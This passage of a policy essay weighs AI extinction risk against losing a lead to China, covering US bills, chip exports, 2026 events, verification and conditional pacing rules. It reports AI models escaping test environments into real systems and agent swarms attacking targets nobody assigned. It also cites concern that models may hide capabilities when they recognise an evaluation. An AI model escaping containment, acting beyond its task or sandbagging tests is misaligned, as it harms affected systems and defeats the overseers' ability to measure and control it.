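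OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set rules on national security and that a patchwork of state laws would weaken American leadership. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and got many of them, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain and gave no figures for either.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His veto message did not mention China. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. In the break-even test, this is a claim that the rule would barely lower the chance of extinction, which would count against it even if no rival existed. Newsom also refused to accept a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He wanted supporters of the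 bill, which required developers to take reasonable care, to show first that it was aimed at the right models. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which gives the state no power to block a model.

### The AI Action Plan and the campaign against state rules

The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), set out more than 90 federal actions. In his introduction, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan also included research on understanding and controlling AI models, and tests of whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House justified the research partly by the military's need for predictable systems. The plan did not discuss extinction.

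The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out AI-related funds. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He wrote that the country was in a race with adversaries and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

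The order treats the loss of lead from regulation as obvious. Scott Alexander estimated that laws such as SB 53 would cause a loss of a few days. His critics thought the true loss was much larger, but they had no measurement either. An agency following Circular A-4 would normally have had to look for one, but the circular doesn't bind the president when he issues an order himself.

### Chip exports

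The United States has not always put staying ahead of China first when deciding whether to sell it advanced chips. The Biden administration began restricting these sales in October 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the restrictions, but it reversed that decision in July. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the far more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The next month the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such exports with a case-by-case review.

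Supporters of the sales argue that they also help protect the lead, because Chinese developers who can buy American chips will stay dependent on them, while a ban would push those developers to perfect their own. That might be right over ten years, but the sales could shrink the lead substantially in the short term. By Alexander's figures, the loss would be eight to 17 months. That is probably too high, but no comparable estimate for a law like SB 53 comes near it. An administration that opposed state rules to protect the lead therefore gave up some of it for revenue and trade. This suggests that officials did not put avoiding strategic loss above every other goal, though it is not an argument for or against SB 53.

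### The September 2026 warnings and the president's answer

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday, September 8, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), though Fortune dates it to Monday. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

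Coxon had worked at both companies and called neither responsible. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust no competitor to be as careful. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed that companies keep building partly out of fear of "less responsible" rivals, which is the same argument that governments make about China.

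In an essay on pacing published that Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI progress. AI had begun to drive its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed placing evaluators inside each company, then limiting the pace of progress within democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

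Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Musk and Hassabis supported the direction but made no specific promises. OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28.

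Amodei also offered a rough answer to the tradeoff, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. This would let them use up the whole lead if necessary. But nobody knows how large the lead is, and a country that used all of it would give its rival about an even chance of being first. Someone who considers a rival's lead a minor loss might reasonably favor a longer slowdown, and someone who fears permanent tyranny might favor a much shorter one.

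Trump dismissed fears of extinction outright on the Thursday before the essay. On Sunday he told reporters that guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He then called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Trump named losing the lead as a risk but treated the chance of extinction as zero. If that chance is zero, no safety rule that gives up any of the lead can break even on extinction risk alone, so he and the laboratory leaders disagreed mainly about how likely extinction is.

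### The Trump–Xi summit and the White House accord

Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because the White House meant "super intelligence", a term the two leaders had agreed to use, as a replacement for "artificial intelligence" in general (Yonhap, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*).

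Holland and Brunnstrom's *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (2026) describes more personal diplomacy than public breakthroughs, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the leaders left unresolved. The trade deals were more specific than those on AI. For instance, China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump's dismissal of the threat to humanity with Xi's remark that AI must develop under human control. An incident channel could still matter in an emergency, and the two sides were probably able to agree on it because neither has to give up any lead.

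On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026), the accord has no legal force, though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering making it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Two weeks after scorning the laboratory leaders' reasons for wanting such measures, Trump had accepted some of them, but only those that didn't slow anyone down.

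### How much proof a government needs to block a model

Hashim and colleagues compare the three main proposals before Congress in December 2026. All three would let a regulator block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would have overridden some state laws, but the company conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

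| Proposal | What has to happen before a model is blocked |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Nothing. The developer may not release an advanced model until the regulator approves it. |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The regulator has to judge the model dangerous, with help from government evaluators inside the company. It may also limit how fast capabilities grow. |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The regulator has to judge the model dangerous, without binding federal safety standards to measure it against. |
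| Anthropic's leaked bill | The government has to show a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. |

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders went further and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Neither measure would require evidence about any particular model.

Each threshold implies a view of the tradeoff. Suppose that blocking one model raises the rival's chance of leading by 1 percentage point. If a rival's lead is one tenth as bad as extinction (G = 0.1), the expected harm from blocking the model is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, on a scale where extinction is 1. Blocking is then worthwhile if the model's chance of causing extinction is above 0.1%. If a rival's lead is half as bad as extinction (G = 0.5), the threshold is 0.5%. Someone who blocked the model only if extinction was more likely than not would be using a threshold of 50%, which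 makes sense only if a rival's lead is 50 times as bad as extinction.

That strict standard suits smaller disasters much better. If the model might instead help someone kill 16 million people, about 0.2% of humanity, the loss would be 0.002, and at G = 0.1 the right threshold would be 50%. A single standard of proof for every catastrophe will therefore be too strict for extinction or too loose for smaller catastrophes.

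Anthropic's wording may be less demanding than it looks, because a judge could accept that a 2% chance of disaster is itself a catastrophic risk. The word "imminent" could be the bigger obstacle, since the government may have to act while the danger still looks distant. A good reason for a high bar, unrelated to China, is that officials could use a low one to punish a company they dislike.

Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market if tests left any doubt unresolved, but a laboratory could keep using it for its own research. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators inside the laboratory could see that research. However, most of that act's measures would not start for 18 months, longer than the six to 12 months in Amodei's warning.

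In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for measures beyond those in the leaked bill, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### China and the European Union

Chinese officials describe development and security as equally important. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to assess the chatbots' security and, in practice, register them with the internet regulator before launch. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as the MONITOR Act would, but the regulator mainly checks for political and other forbidden content. The government is now widening its concerns, and its economic planning agency said on November 3, 2026 that China would speed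 up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

The Qiushi essay published the same month warns about human survival and is the clearest official statement of extinction-level risk. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by jacquesthibs, called its language the strongest on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay names both dangers, though the strategic one is American dominance. Some officials also worry that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued this in September and called for tighter control. Regulations written to protect the Party might also restrain dangerous models, but they would be a poor measure of how much extinction risk Beijing will accept.

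In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control under the accompanying code of practice. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model after evaluating it. The Commission published cost estimates with its 2021 proposal for the law, such as €6,000 to €7,000 for making an average high-risk system comply, but that proposal predated the rules for general-purpose models. European governments said in September 2026 that halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao. Europe has little lead to lose, so its governments fear depending on American or Chinese systems more than losing first place.

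### The missing analysis

No government has published a risk-risk analysis of this choice or set out the inputs to a break-even test for any particular AI rule. The closest American document may be *Defense in Depth* (2024), a report the State Department commissioned from the consulting firm Gladstone AI. Gladstone described both the weaponization of AI and loss of control as potentially extinction-level threats and recommended strict limits on computing power. The department said the report did not represent its views.

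Governments may have secret analyses, and they have understandable reasons not to publish them. A president who announced that staying ahead was worth a 1% chance of extinction would frighten voters, and Beijing could use an official figure for the value of the lead to estimate how much Washington might give up in negotiations. People would also dispute the numbers. But governments have still made these decisions, and without published estimates, outsiders can't tell whether a government judged a risk to be small or never considered it.

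### Interests behind the two arguments

Both the China argument and the extinction argument are useful to some of the people who make them. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) calls the China argument "a self-serving con" and notes that its loudest supporters have a financial stake in AI's growth. Hyams, a former head of the job site Indeed, is on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was either an election trick or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

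*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and about to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing that race. A slowdown that kept companies in their current order would benefit the leading company. Politicians have their own motives, since the debate began less than two months before the midterm elections.

Nvidia profits if Washington believes that chip sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That is a good reason to check the claim, but it isn't evidence for or against it. Whether the claim is true depends on what Chinese companies buy and build.

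Hyams cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and concludes that China is not close to catching up. The estimate may well be right, but Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones anyway, so his conclusion doesn't follow. He argues more convincingly that a slower American industry would also slow the Chinese companies that copy from it.

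Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity. In a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice only if others cooperate too, even a company that truly fears extinction can refuse to slow down alone. For the same reason, a government that keeps racing may still think the danger is large.

A source's motives matter most when its claims are hard for outsiders to check, as with a laboratory's account of its own unreleased models or an intelligence agency's account of China's unreleased models. A company about to sell shares has reasons both to exaggerate its models' power and to play down their dangers, so it is unclear which way its account is biased.

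## Policies that lower both risks or keep choices open

In most of the earlier break-even examples, a safety rule shortens the lead. Some policies don't shorten it and may be risk-superior, meaning they lower one risk without raising another. Others shorten the lead but let a government change course when it learns more. Either kind can affect the risk of war, since a rival that feels shut out may attack. The table gives a rough judgment of six policies.

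| Policy | Extinction-level risk | Lead of the country ahead | Risk of war | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security against model theft | Lower | Longer | Slightly higher if it hides progress | Insiders or state hackers get through |
| Shared safety research | Usually lower | Little change | Lower | The research also makes AI more capable |
| Export controls on chips | Lower only if the leader uses the time for safety | Longer for some years | Higher | Smuggling, rented chips and China's own chips |
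| Verified limits on pace | Much lower if they hold | Little change | Lower | Cheating, or progress that the limit misses |
| Threats of sabotage | Uncertain | Shorter | Higher | False alarms, or detection that comes too late |
| Preparation for any outcome | Slightly lower | Little change | Lower | No recovery is possible after extinction |

### Security and shared safety research

Protecting models and research secrets from theft comes closest to being risk-superior. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by copying them. Parrack thinks laboratories are not on course to keep out a hostile state and would probably need help. A slower pace would give them time to strengthen their security.

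Security could also remove the main objection to a safety rule. In the first break-even example, the rule raised the rival's chance of leading from 20% to 30%. If the government combined the rule with security that kept this chance at 20%, the overall chance of extinction would fall from 11% to 7.8%, and the chance of surviving under the rival's lead would stay at 17%. The combination would then be worthwhile however bad a rival's lead might be. Nobody has shown that security can do this much, and Katzke and Futerman's warning also applies, because a rival that can't spy on a project has more reason to attack it. A government could ease the rival's fears by guarding its models closely while publishing its safety rules and test results.

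A country that shares safety research gives up little of its lead if the research helps people test or control AI without making it more capable. In the 1960s, American officials publicly described the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt them. Safety is harder to separate from capability in AI research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it more useful. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggests a fairly safe way to start, which is for the US government to pay to fix security flaws in open-source code used worldwide.

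### Export controls

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. One lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies. The other stops smuggling, unregulated renting and sales of the H200 chip.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China makes few chips | 2030, if China makes many |
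|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through US companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement of chip controls makes a large difference in 2027, but by 2030 the gap depends even more on China's own factories. China's drive to make its own chips began long before the American restrictions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), which weakens the objection that tighter controls would make it build those factories sooner. Rhodium Group expects Washington to tighten and enforce the controls only a little, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

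More chips improve safety only if the leader uses them to go more carefully. Parrack puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one. He estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The US laboratory could therefore match the Chinese pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. He adds that a steadier pace might not take longer overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

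This argument is weaker if ideas matter more than chips. Brundage and Werner think that controls have slowed China's progress but also led companies such as DeepSeek to use chips more efficiently. They expect China to build very powerful AI eventually, because it has enough skilled engineers and Washington can't keep it short of chips forever. If they are right, export controls give governments more time to reach an agreement but can't replace one.

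### What an agreement with China would limit

An agreement on the pace of AI development needs a quantity to limit. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing would mean, and that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if experts don't develop a better one first.

A cap on the computing power used in training is the simplest option, but it is becoming less reliable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that developers can now improve a model's reasoning substantially after the main training run. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below that level, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

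Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using pretraining loss.

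A limit on loss in the first stage of training would not account for what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where developers reward it for good answers. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. And the limit might push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behavior.

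Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could cheat on such a limit. It could build a brilliant model that never uses the letter Z. The model's measured loss would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also worry about overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but are not allowed to use. Someone could steal it, or a company that left the agreement could use it to catch up very quickly. They still favor the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

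Another option is to cap the computing power that companies spend on improving AI. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would exempt some safety work and some outside use of models, but count doubtful cases toward the cap. Such a cap seems better than a limit on a model's loss alone, since it covers both stages of training and leaves chips for safety research. Kaplan would jointly track a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures could support Amodei's proposal that a laboratory wait for a period after training a new model before using it to build a stronger one.

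### How each side could check compliance

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, distinguishes methods that a country can use alone from those that need the other's cooperation. Alone, a country can look for large data centers in satellite images, estimate how much electricity they use, follow chip sales and recruit spies. This would probably reveal a huge new data center but not what its chips were doing. For that, inspectors would need to visit, count the chips and compare records of their use with the work that the company had declared.

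Brundage and Werner also expect verification to rely on tracking computing power, and they suggest the Joint Verification Experiment as a model. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out ways of checking a limit on the size of the explosions. The two governments had signed a treaty setting that limit in 1974, but it didn't come into force until 1990. AI negotiators may not have 16 years, so it would make sense to try out inspections before agreeing on limits.

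Large violations are easier to catch than small ones. Suppose inspectors visit ten of a country's 100 data centers each month, chosen at random, and always recognize a forbidden project. If the project uses five data centers, they have a 42% chance of finding it in the first month and a 96% chance within six months. If it needs only one, those chances fall to 10% and 47%. Better algorithms therefore make an agreement harder to verify, because they let a cheating country do the same work with fewer chips.

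A secret data center would not be on the inspectors' list, so they would also have to account for every advanced chip. That is easier while a few companies outside China make most of them. Once China makes its own in large numbers, American officials will know less about how many it has, which is another reason to begin early. Inspections also carry a risk, since an inspector who learns how a model works could take that knowledge home. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki admits even publishing OpenAI's loss figures shows competitors where the company stands.

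### What would make each side sign

The Center for American Progress argues that a deal requires mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) likewise notes that hostile governments have worked together to protect the ozone layer and limit nuclear proliferation. He supports a light global compact with shared definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and a joint response to emergencies. The American and Chinese governments could easily sign such a compact, but it would not slow anyone's AI development.

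Brundage and Werner argue for a more ambitious bargain, in which Washington would keep competing but reassure Beijing that it doesn't intend to use AI to destabilize Communist Party rule. Chinese leaders who felt secure in power would have more room to take precautions. Brundage and Werner also see an opportunity in President Trump's taste for deals, since a government that cares less about spreading liberal values has fewer reasons to quarrel with China. An American president would give up little by making such a promise, but Chinese leaders might not believe it, and a later president could break it.

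The United States would need to know that it would keep its lead. In Parrack's figures, it has nine units of computing power to China's one. If each country used half a unit for AI research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. Even with equal research, the United States would therefore have far more AI in use in its economy and armed forces.

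For the same reason, China has little incentive to accept a deal. A limit that froze today's balance would keep China behind for as long as it lasted. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* describes Chinese leaders as more interested in a strong long-term position than in breakthroughs with Trump. They might sign if both countries faced the same limits on research and China received something else it wanted, such as access to chips for ordinary uses or a share in the medical benefits of American AI.

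The two governments are still far from such a bargain. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw more hope for cooperation on the worst dangers. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved when they met again in Shenzhen in November 2026.

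The United States could also begin with limits of its own. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) see domestic limits as a possible first step toward international ones. They too expect such limits to slow Chinese companies that copy American models.

### Salib's proposal to use the threat of throttling

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. The most obvious target is China's access to American chips, whether bought or rented.

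The threat of throttling is meant to make refusing a slowdown less attractive. If Chinese leaders value a mutual slowdown at 40 points and an open race at 50, they will refuse the slowdown. If throttling would cut the value of the race to 30, they should accept. This works only if they believe that the United States will carry out the threat if they refuse and drop it if they sign. Restricting chips regardless of what China does removes this incentive to sign.

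The main objection is that pressure may start the race it is meant to end. Brundage and Werner warn that if Beijing saw American AI as a threat to the Party's survival, it might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan, or combine its AI companies into a single national champion. They also think China could build a gigantic data center much faster than the United States could. Chinese analysts say pressure alone won't move Xi (CBS News, *Chinese analysts say Trump should "understand pressure doesn't work"*).

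The strength of the objection depends on how likely the threat is to succeed and how much failure would raise the risk. If a deal would lower the chance of extinction by 4 percentage points and a failed threat would raise it by 2, the threat is worth making if it has more than a one-in-three chance of success. If failure would raise the risk by 6 points, the chance of success must be above 60%. Nobody has good evidence for these figures, but an offer that lets China gain something by signing should make success more likely in both cases.

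### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a harsher form of pressure in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a country would sabotage any rival that seemed about to gain control of the world through superintelligence. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and escalate to missile strikes on data centers. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying to take control. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

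The plan has the advantage of not depending on trust or a treaty. Its supporters also say that governments would be tempted to sabotage a dangerous project anyway, so it is better to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack and to build data centers far from cities.

Critics doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but progress toward superintelligence may come from a new algorithm that satellites can't detect. An attack might therefore come too late or hit a harmless project. If the chance of a serious false alarm were 5% each year, the chance of at least one within ten years would be about 40%. Sabotage may also delay a project by only a few months. If a country expects sabotage, it will hide and scatter its data centers, which makes its intentions harder to read and a verified agreement harder to reach.

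Threats of minor sabotage may slightly discourage a reckless project, but a policy that relies on threats to bomb a nuclear power's laboratories could itself cause a catastrophe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### Preparing for any outcome

In RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, Frelinger and Mueller propose making an attack less useful. Inspired by developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, they want to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A country that could absorb an attack, and still defend itself if it came second in the race to AGI, would have less reason to rush or to strike first.

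Jackson extends the idea to the economy. Suppose the first country to reach advanced AI gains 100 points a year from it but loses 40 a year to accidents. A second country starts two years later, gains 90 a year and loses 10. Eight years after the first country started, both have a net gain of 480 points, and from then on the more careful country is ahead.

By lowering G, preparation makes stricter safety rules easier to justify, but it can't replace them, because it does little against extinction itself.

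### The value of waiting

Economists have a general argument for keeping choices open. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that people who expect to learn more should require a larger expected benefit before making a choice they can't reverse. Claude Henry showed the same in a separate paper that year. For example, a government that waits to dam a valley can still build the dam later, but if it builds now, it can't restore the valley after learning how valuable it was.

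For example, suppose a government can launch an AI system that brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 90 if it isn't, and the chance that it is unsafe is 8%. Launching it now has an expected value of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90 = 2. Suppose waiting a year brings a loss of 1 but reveals for certain whether the system is safe. The government then launches it only if it is safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.92 × 10 − 1 = 8.2. The chance to learn makes waiting better by 6.2, even though launching now also has a positive expected value.

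A rival can cancel the advantage of waiting. If waiting also brings a 20% chance of a permanent strategic loss of 40, its expected value falls by 8 to just 0.2, and the government should launch now. With a loss of that size, waiting is better only if the chance of it is below 15.5%. Because extinction and a lost lead may both be permanent, the choice depends on how likely each loss is to be permanent and how much the government would learn by waiting. A lead of a few months is often recoverable, as Chinese companies have shown by repeatedly catching up.

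In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that makes many industries more productive but might cause a disaster. An industry that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, and usually faster as time passes without a disaster and people grow more confident in it. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

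This supports using AI first where mistakes do limited harm, such as in customer service, and only later in power grids or weapons. It is less useful for decisions about building superintelligence, because the model doesn't include a foreign rival, and years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety if each new system is much more capable than the last.

### A rule that starts and ends on set conditions

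A government can combine caution with protection for its lead by passing a restriction now that takes effect only if certain things happen. An American version might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Outside evaluators find that AI has tripled the speed of a laboratory's research. |
| Restriction | All American laboratories cut the computing power they use to improve AI, enough to halve their pace. |
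| Condition on the rival | The cut ends after 60 days unless China accepts the same limit and inspections. |
| End date | The cut ends after 12 months unless Congress renews it, or sooner if laboratories meet a stated standard for monitoring their models. |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measurements that the trigger could be based on. They would track how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. The paper also proposes letting outside evaluators verify the figures.

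The rule limits how much of its lead the United States can lose if China refuses. Sixty days at half speed would lose it 30 days of progress, about a third of a 93-day lead or an eighth of an eight-month one. If China accepts, both countries slow down and the lead barely changes. If China accepts and then cheats, and inspectors need three months to notice, the United States loses about six more weeks. China could pass the same rule for itself, with the United States as the country that must accept or refuse. If the race is a stag hunt, in which each side would slow down if it expected the other to, the rule lets either side go first without slowing down alone for long.

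Sixty days may be too short to negotiate inspections, so diplomats would have to prepare them before the trigger. Overhang could also build up during the restriction, and companies would know from the fixed end date exactly when they could use it. Easing the limit in steps would reduce the resulting jump.

### Triggers that come too late

A trigger is useful only if people can still act when it goes off. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds from OpenAI's figures that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A threshold 0.044 below the current loss would have been two years away at the old rate, but is less than three and a half months away at the new one. A regulator who needs six months to respond would now have to set the trigger at least 0.078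 above the danger point, instead of 0.011.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A model that recognizes a test might hide the ability that would trigger the restriction. One remedy is to start the restriction on a fixed date unless evaluators can show that AI is still below the threshold. The restriction would then take effect if the evidence was unclear, which would give laboratories a reason to help the evaluators.

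Earlier triggers produce more false alarms, and each one uses up some of the lead. In the bell-curve model above, losing one month of a three-month lead raises the rival's chance of leading from 23% to 31%. At G = 0.1, the expected loss is about 0.008. If a timely restriction would lower the chance of extinction by 3 percentage points, a government should accept between three and four false alarms for each real one. At G = 0.5, it should accept less than one.
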